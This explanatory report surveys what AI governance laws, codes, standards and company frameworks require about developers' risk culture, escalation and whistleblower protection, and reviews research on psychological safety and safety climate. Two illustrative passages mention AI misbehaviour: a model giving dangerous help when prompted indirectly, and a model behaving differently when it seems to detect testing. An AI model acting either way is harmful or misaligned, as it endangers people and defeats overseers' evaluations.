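# What AI governance frameworks require about the organisational culture and internal decision processes of developers

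## The frameworks, how binding they are, and the terms used

AI governance frameworks are the laws, codes, standards and guidance that set out how developers should manage the risks of artificial intelligence. A *developer* is a company that trains and releases AI models, and a *frontier developer* is one that trains the most capable ones. Most of their text concerns the models, such as which dangers to test for, how to guard against theft, and what to publish. A smaller part concerns the company itself, such as who decides whether to release a model, who may object, how a warning reaches someone who can act on it, and what the company rewards its staff for.

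To see why that part matters, suppose a tester finds, a week before launch, that a new model will help with a dangerous task if asked in a roundabout way. If she tells a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, the finding may end up on a list of things to fix later. If she tells someone who can delay the launch and loses nothing by doing so, the company may spend the week fixing the problem. A better test would make no difference in the first case, because the test had already found the problem.

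The *go/no-go decision* is the formal decision on whether to train a model, use it internally, release it or hold it back. *Escalation* means passing a warning or an unresolved disagreement up to someone with authority to act on it. An *internal reporting channel* is a set route, often anonymous, for staff to raise concerns inside the company, and it matters most when an employee's own manager is blocking the concern. *Whistleblower protection* is legal protection from retaliation for people who disclose wrongdoing or danger.

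Two more terms come from banking and auditing. *Effective challenge* is critical review by people with the knowledge, independence and standing to change a decision. A tester's review does not qualify if nobody has to respond to it, however well the tester understands the problem. The *three lines model* divides duties among those who run a risky activity, those who monitor its risk, and those who audit both. At an AI developer, these might be the team building the model, a separate risk team, and internal audit.

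*Safety culture* means the shared habits and expectations that determine how an organisation's staff treat risk. Financial regulators and EU documents usually call it *risk culture*. *Psychological safety* is a narrower term for team members' shared belief that they can speak up, disagree or admit error without punishment. A team can have a high level of psychological safety and still be careless if nobody thinks the problems raised are worth a delay.

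### The instruments

The oldest of the main instruments, the AI Risk Management Framework, is not binding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published version 1.0 in January 2023 for any organisation that builds, deploys, evaluates or buys AI systems. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage, and most of the organisational material is under "govern". A companion Playbook suggests actions for each function, and organisations can use as many or as few as they like. NIST is revising both texts. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) opened for public comment a draft successor called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The draft keeps the four functions. The 2023 framework is still the latest finished version, and the revised Playbook will follow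 once the new framework is complete.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and regular reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Adoption is voluntary, but a developer that wants a certificate has to satisfy an outside auditor, and a customer can make the certificate a condition of doing business. The auditor certifies the management process, not the safety of a particular model.

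The EU AI Act (2024) is law across the European Union. Its Article 55 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. Kodama and Chen (2026) give the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver, in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older ones comply.

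The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, could not enforce the Act's rules for these models during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August, with additional Article 55 questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems start later, and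 the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives their new starting dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. In this report, *EU Code* means the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the only one of its three chapters that deals with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the whole Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts, and confirms that developers can show compliance with the Act by adhering to it. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has declined to sign.

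Commitment 8 is the main organisational commitment in the EU Code. It covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk, what resources they have, and the company's risk culture. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, analyses how to interpret that commitment. It identifies four responsibilities that a signatory must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The last three correspond fairly closely to the three lines, with oversight above them. The report also offers a checklist and priorities for implementation. These are recommendations about a voluntary code, so a developer does not break any rule merely by ignoring an item on the checklist.

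In the United States the binding rules come from states:

- **California.** SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties fall on "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It combines published safety policies with incident reports and whistleblower protections.
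- **New York.** The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as harmonising directly with the Californian rules, though Kodama and Chen note that it demands more detail in a developer's published policy.
- **Illinois.** Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the signing of SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, to 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to add independent safety audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure and whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027, and the duties on published policies and audits a year later.

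MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety policies, despite the federal government's active opposition to state rules.

The remaining instrument is the *company safety framework*, a developer's own published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Many companies promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one and six that had promised to but had not,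 including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

### A scale of bindingness

It is easy to read "the framework calls for an independent risk team" and come away with the wrong idea of what would happen to a developer that had none. It might face a fine, or some extra paperwork, or nothing at all. Five steps cover the possibilities, from strongest to weakest:

1. *Legal duty.* A law orders the practice, and an authority can penalise a developer that omits it.
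2. *Accepted way of showing compliance.* No law orders the practice itself, but a regulator accepts it as evidence that the developer meets a broader legal duty. A developer that does something else has to prove that its alternative is good enough.
3. *Example or indicator.* The text lists the practice as one instance of how to meet a broader commitment, or as a sign that a developer is meeting it. Leaving it out is not a breach in itself. The list attached to the EU Code's measure on risk culture has this standing.
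4. *Suggestion.* Voluntary guidance recommends the practice, and a developer can ignore it without legal consequence.
5. *Silence.* The instrument has no wording on the practice.

The second step is more binding than the word "voluntary" implies. Under Article 55, a developer that does not sign the EU Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission says it expects such a developer to explain how it complies, for instance through a gap analysis that compares its own measures with the Code's. The Commission also warns that the developer may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta may therefore refuse the Code's methods, but it must justify its own.

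The table shows how binding each instrument is overall. Individual provisions are often less binding, and any instrument may omit a given point.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 | General standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Playbook | Any organisation working with AI | Version 1.0 in use; draft successor open for comment | Suggestion |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts it | In use since December 2023 | Suggestion, but a condition of the certificate for those who want one |
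| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Legal duty |
| EU Code | Signatories | In use, with the Commission's endorsement | Accepted way of showing compliance; some parts are examples or indicators |
| Company safety frameworks | The company that wrote the policy | In use; companies revise them often | Suggestion on their own; legal duty where a statute enforces them |
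| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | In force since 1 January 2026 | Legal duty |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Legal duty from that date |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Takes effect 1 January 2027; policy and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Legal duty from those dates |

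### How a company's own policy becomes enforceable

Company safety frameworks differ from the other entries in the table because a law can move them from near the bottom of the scale to the top without changing their text. SB 53 does this through two provisions, both quoted by Kodama and Chen. One requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The other sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

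A company might promise in its framework that the head of safety will approve every release in writing. Before 2026, a release without that approval would have been embarrassing if it had become public. Since January 2026, California has been able to penalise it. If the framework says only that executives "may consult" the head of safety, skipping the consultation is not a violation, because the company did not promise to consult.

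The legislature requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company write it. This has an advantage, since nobody is sure yet what the right internal process is, and if the legislature had prescribed one in 2025, it could well have chosen the wrong one. But because the company is bound by what it writes, its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will". The law limits this a little by listing topics the framework must cover, including internal governance practices, and by separately penalising false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can still cover a required topic in terms that are truthful but vague.

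Stelling and colleagues observe that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Whether a commitment is binding may also depend on which document contains it. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the researchers judged more comprehensive. If the penalty applies only to the document a company publishes to comply with the statute, a commitment found only in the other document is probably still voluntary, at least under this provision.

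The fines are also small. For a developer just over the $500 million revenue line, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest companies it is far less, though repeated violations would add up. The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover is much higher, but it is less directly tied to whether a company follows its own framework. A signatory to the EU Code must also write a safety framework, allocate responsibilities in it and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Departing from that framework weakens the company's evidence that it complies with the Act, but the fine is for failing the Act's duties.

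New York and Illinois would probably turn company promises into legal duties in much the same way as California, if the three states' enforcement mechanisms are as similar as MultiState finds. In Illinois, this would begin in 2028, when its framework duty takes effect.

### Measuring what the company frameworks promise

If the law enforces whatever a company has written, the wording of these documents matters. The most detailed study of that wording so far is by Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI.

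The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Governance covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency. On each criterion, a framework gets one of seven marks, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. A mark of 25% means the text addresses the point partially and with little detail, and 50% means it sets out a structured approach with important gaps. Firm commitments, such as "we will", score higher than discretionary ones, such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked the results for consistency.

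Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and the researchers say low scores may be natural in so young a field. The scores are more informative when compared with what they call the peer ceiling, the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion. That company would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. The actual median on governance is 20%, and this gap is the widest in any of the four groups. Some companies have made strong written commitments on governance, but these are scattered across the industry, and most companies have not adopted each other's.

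The study measures text, so a careful company can score badly because its document is thin, and a company that doesn't follow its own document can still score well. As an example of poor follow-through, the researchers cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the usual report on a model's tests and limits), although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. They also score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could earn marks for hiring an outside auditor and then choose one that lacks the expertise or independence for the job.

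The focus on wording produces some surprising rankings. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating project that looks at a wider range of conduct, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit commitments and DeepMind's frequent use of discretionary phrases. They also disclose a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third overall and second on governance. A framework that SaferAI helped to draft is likely to suit the assessment's criteria.

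The scores are also dated, because companies have kept revising their frameworks. Anthropic's 34% is based on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which it replaced with version 3 in February 2026. Each score describes the wording of one version, and the company may have strengthened or dropped the commitment since.

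## What the frameworks say about culture itself

The most developed provision on culture is Measure 8.3 of the EU Code. In the final text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take "appropriate measures" to ensure that those responsible for managing systemic risk "take a reasoned and balanced approach" to it.

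The promise to promote a healthy culture has no stated limit, so it presumably covers the whole company. The part about a balanced approach covers only people the company has given a role in managing systemic risk, who can range from board members to operational teams. The Code's glossary defines neither "risk culture" nor "healthy". Instead, the measure lists seven "examples of indicators".

### The seven indicators

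A company would need different evidence for each one:

1. *Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.* Internal announcements and recordings of staff meetings would show this, but they are easy to produce. A chief executive can explain the framework well in March and wave a risky model through in June. It would be more informative to know what leaders told staff when a safety finding threatened a launch date.
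2. *Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk, and challenge them.* The best evidence is probably the minutes of release meetings, if they record who objected, who answered and whether the decision changed. Suppose ten releases in a row went through without an objection. The models may all have been fine, or people may have kept quiet, and the minutes alone won't settle which.
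3. *Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment.* Bonus criteria and reporting lines would show this. The independence is for staff who assess and mitigate systemic risk, not for the product team whose model they are assessing.
4. *Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.* The evidence is the survey itself, including the questions and the response rate. The Code sets no minimum score, so a company could cite a survey in which 55% of staff felt comfortable.
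5. *Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.* A log of reports, response times and outcomes would help. The number of reports is hard to interpret, since zero could mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody trusts the channel. It is easier to judge whether the company acts, because a reviewer can follow a single report from receipt to outcome.
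6. *The company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy readily available.* A dated notice and a web page are enough to prove this, which makes it the easiest of the seven to check. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies, quotes this indicator in its assessment of their reporting culture.
7. *The company does not retaliate against people who disclose systemic risks.* The wording is broad. It covers dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment, and it protects anyone with reasonable grounds to believe the information. But a company can't produce a document that proves it never retaliates. A reviewer would have to look at severance contracts and at what happened to people after they spoke up. In its entry on Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute noted that no whistleblowing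 or retaliation incidents had become public since its summer 2025 edition. That is mildly reassuring, but it is also what one would see if nobody had tried.

The list mixes things a company does with results it has to achieve. Sending the annual notice takes an afternoon, while a good survey result depends on staff answers that management can't simply dictate. A company that wants to show a healthy culture with little effort will therefore begin with the notice, but the AI Office would learn more from the survey.

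### How much of this is compulsory

The word "will" makes promoting a healthy culture a firm commitment. The indicators are less binding because they are examples and an "and/or" links the last two. A signatory does not break the Code merely by never running an anonymous survey.

Commitment 8 has stronger wording in Measure 8.2 than in Measure 8.3. The resources that a company allocates under Measure 8.2 "will include" staff, money, information and computing power, and the glossary defines "including" and its grammatical variations to mean that the items listed are the minimum. Measure 8.3 uses "examples" instead, so it sets no minimum.

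Measure 8.1, on responsibilities, also contains a safe harbour. A signatory can presume it has fulfilled the measure if it adopts all the arrangements described there, as appropriate to its risks. These include a board committee for oversight and an executive who monitors risk without running research or products. Measure 8.3 has no safe harbour. A signatory with all seven indicators has good evidence of a healthy culture, but the AI Office could still conclude that its culture is unhealthy.

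Because Measure 8.3 treats non-retaliation as an example, a signatory that fires an employee for warning a regulator has not automatically breached the measure. It may well have broken the EU's whistleblower directive, which a recital in the Code leaves fully in force. But the AI Act applies that directive to reports of infringements of the Act, while the non-retaliation indicator covers information about systemic risks. The indicator could therefore matter more than the directive when an employee warns about a dangerous model before anyone has broken a rule.

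A signatory that ignored all seven indicators would be in a much worse position than one that skipped only the survey. The glossary defines "appropriate" measures as those "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and a recital requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of that purpose. The glossary counts Commitment 8 among the "governance mitigations" for systemic risk. This probably brings work on culture under Measure 10.1, which requires signatories to keep track of their risk processes, measures and key decisions so they can show them to the AI Office on request. A signatory with no record of such work would struggle to argue that it had promoted a healthy risk culture.

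### How the wording changed between drafts

Independent experts wrote the Code in four published versions. The clause on culture became firmer across these versions. Non-retaliation became a separate commitment but later lost that status.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) limited its measure on risk ownership to responsibility and resources at executive and board level, with no clause on culture. A separate measure committed signatories to provide whistleblowing channels and protections, and to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints if one was operating. The draft asked readers whether further whistleblowing measures would help companies assess and mitigate systemic risk.

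The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission dates to 19 December 2024, was the first version of the code to mention culture. It said signatories "are encouraged to promote a healthy risk culture". The drafters explained that they had added voluntary measures, such as promoting this culture, because unnamed stakeholders had suggested stronger oversight. Like the final version, the passage mentioned tone from the top, open challenge and incentives. Its incentives included "rewards for cautious behaviour and internal flagging of risks", but the final version does not mention rewards.

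The same draft greatly expanded the whistleblowing text. Companies with more than 50 employees would set up confidential channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The drafters took these duties from the whistleblower directive because stakeholders wanted the most important ones repeated in the Code. The drafters also proposed performance indicators, such as records of reports by type and of response times. The indicators for the commitment that contained the culture clause covered roles, resources and audit, but none measured culture.

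In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made promoting a healthy risk culture a commitment. It also replaced the whistleblowing commitment with a shorter one, under which signatories would not retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and would remind workers every year of the AI Office mailbox, if one existed. The draft removed performance indicators from the whole Code and tightened its reporting commitments instead.

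The final version of July 2025 kept the commitment on culture but weakened the non-retaliation provision by making it the last example under Measure 8.3. The provision's wording became broader, however, changing from "any worker" to "any person" and listing the forms retaliation can take.

The drafters have not explained this change directly, though the chairs' statement on the final text mentions difficult trade-offs and legal constraints in general terms. One plausible reason is that the directive already bans much of the same conduct, so a separate commitment would have seemed redundant. But the chairs evidently did not think the directive was enough, because in the same statement they cite "the limitations of current legal protections" and recommend that the AI Office set up its own channel for AI whistleblowers. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a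 position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for a shorter and simpler Code but does not press for this change or mention culture or retaliation.

### NIST and ISO

NIST's framework has a whole category on culture, called GOVERN 4, under which "organizational teams are committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk". NIST divides it into three outcomes:

- **GOVERN 4.1:** the organisation has policies and practices to foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset" in designing, developing, deploying and using AI.
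- **GOVERN 4.2:** teams document the risks and potential impacts of their technology, and communicate about the impacts more broadly.
- **GOVERN 4.3:** the organisation has practices that enable testing, the identification of incidents and the sharing of information.

Only 4.1 concerns how people think, and its outcome is still only that policies exist. The other two concern documents and procedures. A company could meet all three without knowing whether its engineers feel able to object to a launch. This may be deliberate. NIST expects organisations to benefit from a "purpose-driven culture" after they have put the structures, processes and teams in place, which suggests that culture partly follows from structure. But NIST also gives leaders a direct role, writing that "senior leadership sets the tone for risk management". Research from other industries bears on whether either route makes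 an organisation safer.

NIST's *AI RMF Playbook* (2022), first published in full in March 2023, gives more practical advice. For GOVERN 4.1, it suggests policies that promote effective challenge of design and deployment decisions, through means such as the three lines, model audits or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). The stated aim is to reduce *groupthink*, the tendency of a close team to agree because disagreement feels disloyal. The Playbook also suggests involving legal, compliance and risk staff in design from the start, rewarding a safety-first mindset and protecting insiders who report serious problems. For 4.2, it mainly suggests regular impact assessments, and for 4.3, testing and procedures for handling and disclosing incidents.

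These suggestions are more specific than anything in Measure 8.3. Giving a red team a slot on the agenda shows a company what "allowing challenge" could mean in practice more clearly than "tone from the top" does. The suggestions are also less binding, because everything in the framework and the Playbook is voluntary.

NIST's draft successor to the framework keeps the "govern" function, but the finished version may not keep the wording of GOVERN 4, and the Playbook may not keep its suggested actions for GOVERN 4.

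ISO/IEC 42001 gives culture less weight. Its leadership clause requires top management to support the AI management system with a policy, objectives and resources. According to a note to the clause, managers can show their commitment by encouraging and modelling a culture of responsible AI, but notes in ISO standards only explain requirements. An auditor could therefore ask about culture, but could not refuse a certificate just because managers had done nothing about it. In practice, culture has about the same standing as an indicator in the EU Code.

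### The state laws

California's SB 53 does not require developers to promote a safety culture. Its closest provisions are whistleblower protections, which the Future of Life Institute describes as covering reports of violations and of specific, substantial dangers to the public. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 probably don't require it either, since MultiState found that the three laws closely match.

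Commitments about culture can still become enforceable in California if a company writes them into its own framework. A large frontier developer that promised an annual staff survey on safety and then cancelled it could face a penalty, although SB 53 doesn't mention surveys. This may happen to developers that write one document for both California and the EU. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and also on SB 53, and includes a section called "Promotion of a healthy risk culture". A company that filled in that section with firm promises would take on obligations in California beyond those in the statute.

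### What companies have promised

Most companies have written very little about culture in their frameworks. The SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues scored culture on separate criteria, including tone from the top and risk culture.

On tone from the top, Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon each scored 50%. Anthropic called its policy a "first-of-its-kind public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. G42 emphasised "proactive risk identification and mitigation". xAI's score was based partly on its statement that it "seriously considers safety and security" and its frank warnings about misuse and loss of control. Amazon said it aimed not to expose capabilities that could create severe risks. Meta and Google DeepMind each scored 10%. Meta promised to release models "responsibly" but gave no details, and DeepMind mainly noted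 that its framework complements Google's existing practices.

These phrases are weak evidence about leadership, because a communications team can write that a company takes safety seriously even if the chief executive has never delayed a launch. The criterion does separate companies that publicly acknowledge severe risks from those that barely do. This has some value because staff can quote the acknowledgement to their managers.

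Scores for risk culture were lower, with eight of the twelve companies at 10% or less. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%. Its framework refers to "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers" and describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams to find early signs of risk. Anthropic received 50% for mandatory periodic training in information security, which builds habits for protecting models from theft more than for deciding whether to release them. xAI also received 50%, partly for saying that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI.

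NVIDIA's text scores well because it describes specific activities, so someone could ask when the last drill took place, who attended and what changed afterwards. Promises about speaking up can be checked in the same way, and Anthropic and G42 scored 90% on these, largely for anonymous reporting routes. Companies seem much less able, or willing, to write specific commitments about culture in general than about a reporting channel or a drill.

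### Are such clauses too vague to enforce?

Stelling and colleagues argue that vague commitments in company frameworks make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. The same objection applies to Measure 8.3. Suppose a signatory's chief executive emails all staff the safety framework and a link to the whistleblower policy once a year, but the company runs no surveys and nobody can remember an objection changing a release decision. The AI Office could argue that this is not "appropriate" given the Code's purpose. The company could reply that it has satisfied two of the seven examples and that the Code makes none of them compulsory. It is hard to say who would win, and a regulator with limited staff might prefer to pursue a clearer breach, such as a missing evaluation or a late incident report.

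The main reply is that culture differs between companies, so detailed rules would produce paperwork without changing behaviour. A laboratory of eighty people might handle disagreement well in a weekly meeting that everyone attends. A company with tens of thousands of staff needs formal routes, so the same rule could burden the first and be too weak for the second. The European Commission's experts raised a related concern about measurement in the second draft. They wanted measures that companies could not easily circumvent and warned against unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics". Culture is difficult to measure except by proxy. If a regulator required a minimum number of internal reports, for example, managers could meet the target by encouraging trivial ones.

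Industry papers make the paperwork argument about other parts of the Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, also in the German lobby register, objected to six-monthly reviews of company frameworks because they would divert safety engineers and researchers to "redundant documentation". The paper on the third draft objected to requiring specific qualifications, such as a PhD, for people who evaluate models, since teams with different backgrounds can do the work well. Neither paper discusses culture, but the same reasoning applies to it. A rule on how staff should challenge a decision could suit one company's way of working and obstruct another's. But both papers come from the industry that would have to comply, and neither estimates how much time would be lost.

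The reply is convincing for tone and open challenge, which depend heavily on the people involved, but much less so for the annual notice and the ban on retaliation. Firing someone for a truthful warning means the same thing in a small laboratory as in a large company, and a ban on it creates almost no paperwork. The third draft's non-retaliation commitment was a single sentence.

The Code could have extended the safe harbour in Measure 8.1 to the harder parts of culture, presuming that a company has a healthy culture if it runs an anonymous survey, answers every internal report and records objections to release decisions. A company could still have taken a different approach if it explained why that approach was better. This would have given the AI Office specific practices to ask about without forcing every company to follow the same model. However, it would also have given companies a reason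 to run the survey and file the results without doing anything more.

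## Psychological safety and safety culture: the evidence and the rules in other industries

Measure 8.3 of the EU Code and NIST's GOVERN 4 both assume that an organisation's culture affects how safely it works. Research in hospitals, factories and software teams partly supports this, but most of it shows only correlation, and almost none of it concerns AI developers. The nuclear, aviation and car industries have had rules on culture for longer, so their experience shows what regulators can and can't do about culture.

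### How culture is supposed to prevent accidents

The people closest to the work usually see a problem first. At an AI developer, that might be an engineer who tests a model and notices that it behaves differently when it appears to detect that it is being tested. Senior managers find out only if the engineer speaks up and everyone in between passes the message on.

The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) lists barriers to speaking up that Amy Edmondson, the Harvard Business School researcher whose work made psychological safety a standard topic, described at a 2024 workshop. They include oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Someone who speaks up faces the personal consequences immediately, while the benefit goes mostly to other people and may never be visible. If an engineer delays a launch so that the company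 can fix a fault, colleagues will remember the delay without seeing the harm it prevented.

Managers can then filter out what the engineer says. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that managers at each level have incentives to perform well and report good news, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information relevant to its decisions. If there are four layers between a test team and the chief executive, and each passes on 70% of the worrying findings it receives, only 24% reach the chief executive. The chief executive then has a badly mistaken picture of the risk, even though no manager has hidden very much.

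A good culture is supposed to make speaking up less risky and managers less inclined to soften bad news, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the news. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank was reluctant to hear news that threatened its growth, and it responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in the run that followed.

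### What the research found

Edmondson's best-known result came from a 1996 study of hospital nursing units. She surveyed the teams on how well they worked together and compared their answers with the number of medication errors detected in each unit. She expected better teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better scores had more detected errors. A second researcher, who did not know the survey results, then observed the units and found large differences in how openly staff talked about mistakes. The most plausible explanation is that the better teams reported more of their errors rather than making more.

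Her 1999 study surveyed work teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help and discussing errors, and tended to perform better. Both studies were correlational, so neither showed that raising psychological safety prevents accidents. But the hospital result matters for regulators of AI developers, because it means a low number of internal reports can be a bad sign.

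#### Safety climate and accidents

There is more evidence on *safety climate*, meaning employees' shared perceptions of their organisation's safety policies and practices. Climate is easier to measure than culture because researchers can use a questionnaire. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined 90 studies of workplace safety from industries including manufacturing, health care and offshore oil. They calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative correlation here means that a better climate goes with fewer accidents.

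The correlation with accidents and injuries was −0.14 for individual workers' perceptions, based on more than 27,000 people, and −0.39 for the average perceptions of whole groups, based on 421 groups. Squaring these figures shows that climate statistically accounts for about 2% of the variation in accidents for individuals and 15% for groups. The group result is large enough to matter in practice. It also fits the idea that culture is shared, since one worker's opinion of the company is a poor guide to how colleagues behave.

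Workers themselves reported 92% of the individual-level measures of safe behaviour and accidents, so the same person often rated the climate and described the outcome. Someone unhappy at work may answer negatively on both. At group level, 64% of the measures came from records or outside observers, and the link with accidents was stronger in medical and official injury records (−0.42) than in self-reports (−0.21). This comparison is weak because only two group studies used self-reported accidents, but it does not suggest that self-reporting created the link.

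The direction of cause is harder to establish. A good climate might prevent injuries, but having few injuries might persuade staff that management cares about safety. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards. At group level, past injuries predicted climate slightly better (−0.29) than climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures, so both explanations could be partly right. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a 2025 study, found a strong link between climate and safety performance but still called for more research to establish causality.

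Beus and his co-authors also found that climate surveys predicted injuries less well as the period after the survey grew longer. This is a reason to doubt that the AI Office would learn much from one staff survey a year at a company that releases several models in that time. Staff's belief that management was committed to safety predicted later injuries better than any other part of climate, with a correlation of −0.30. That gives some support to the emphasis on leadership in both the EU Code and NIST's framework, although the finding concerns what staff believed about their managers, which may differ from what managers announce.

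Under-reporting complicates all these figures. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress*, a 2023 study, cites earlier work that found more under-reporting where the safety climate was poor. If frightened workers hide accidents, the worst workplaces look safer than they are, and the link between climate and accidents could be stronger than measured.

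#### Does changing the climate help?

A regulator needs evidence of what happens when an organisation tries to improve, which correlations can't provide. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of attempts to reduce accidents, 16 of them randomised trials. Efforts to improve safety climate, for instance by training leaders to talk about safety, had modest effects over short follow-up periods. Engineering changes that removed a hazard worked better, particularly when they did not depend on workers choosing to use them. The review's categories also included attempts to change safety culture, meaning the deeper assumptions that staff take for granted, but its summary of findings gives no effect for these.

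The review covers physical injuries and its searches ended in 2015, so its relevance to AI is indirect. Still, an AI developer could do something similar to an engineering change by building its release system so that nobody can deploy a model until the required tests are complete. Fewer steps would then depend on an individual's courage, but culture would still matter because someone has to choose the right tests and admit when the results look bad.

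#### Software teams and AI developers

Software engineering is closer to AI development than factory work is. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) maps 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026. Sixty-seven had evidence on productivity and 25 on software quality, and the reported associations with psychological safety were mostly favourable. In the studies on quality, the usual explanation was that people in psychologically safe teams share knowledge and report errors earlier.

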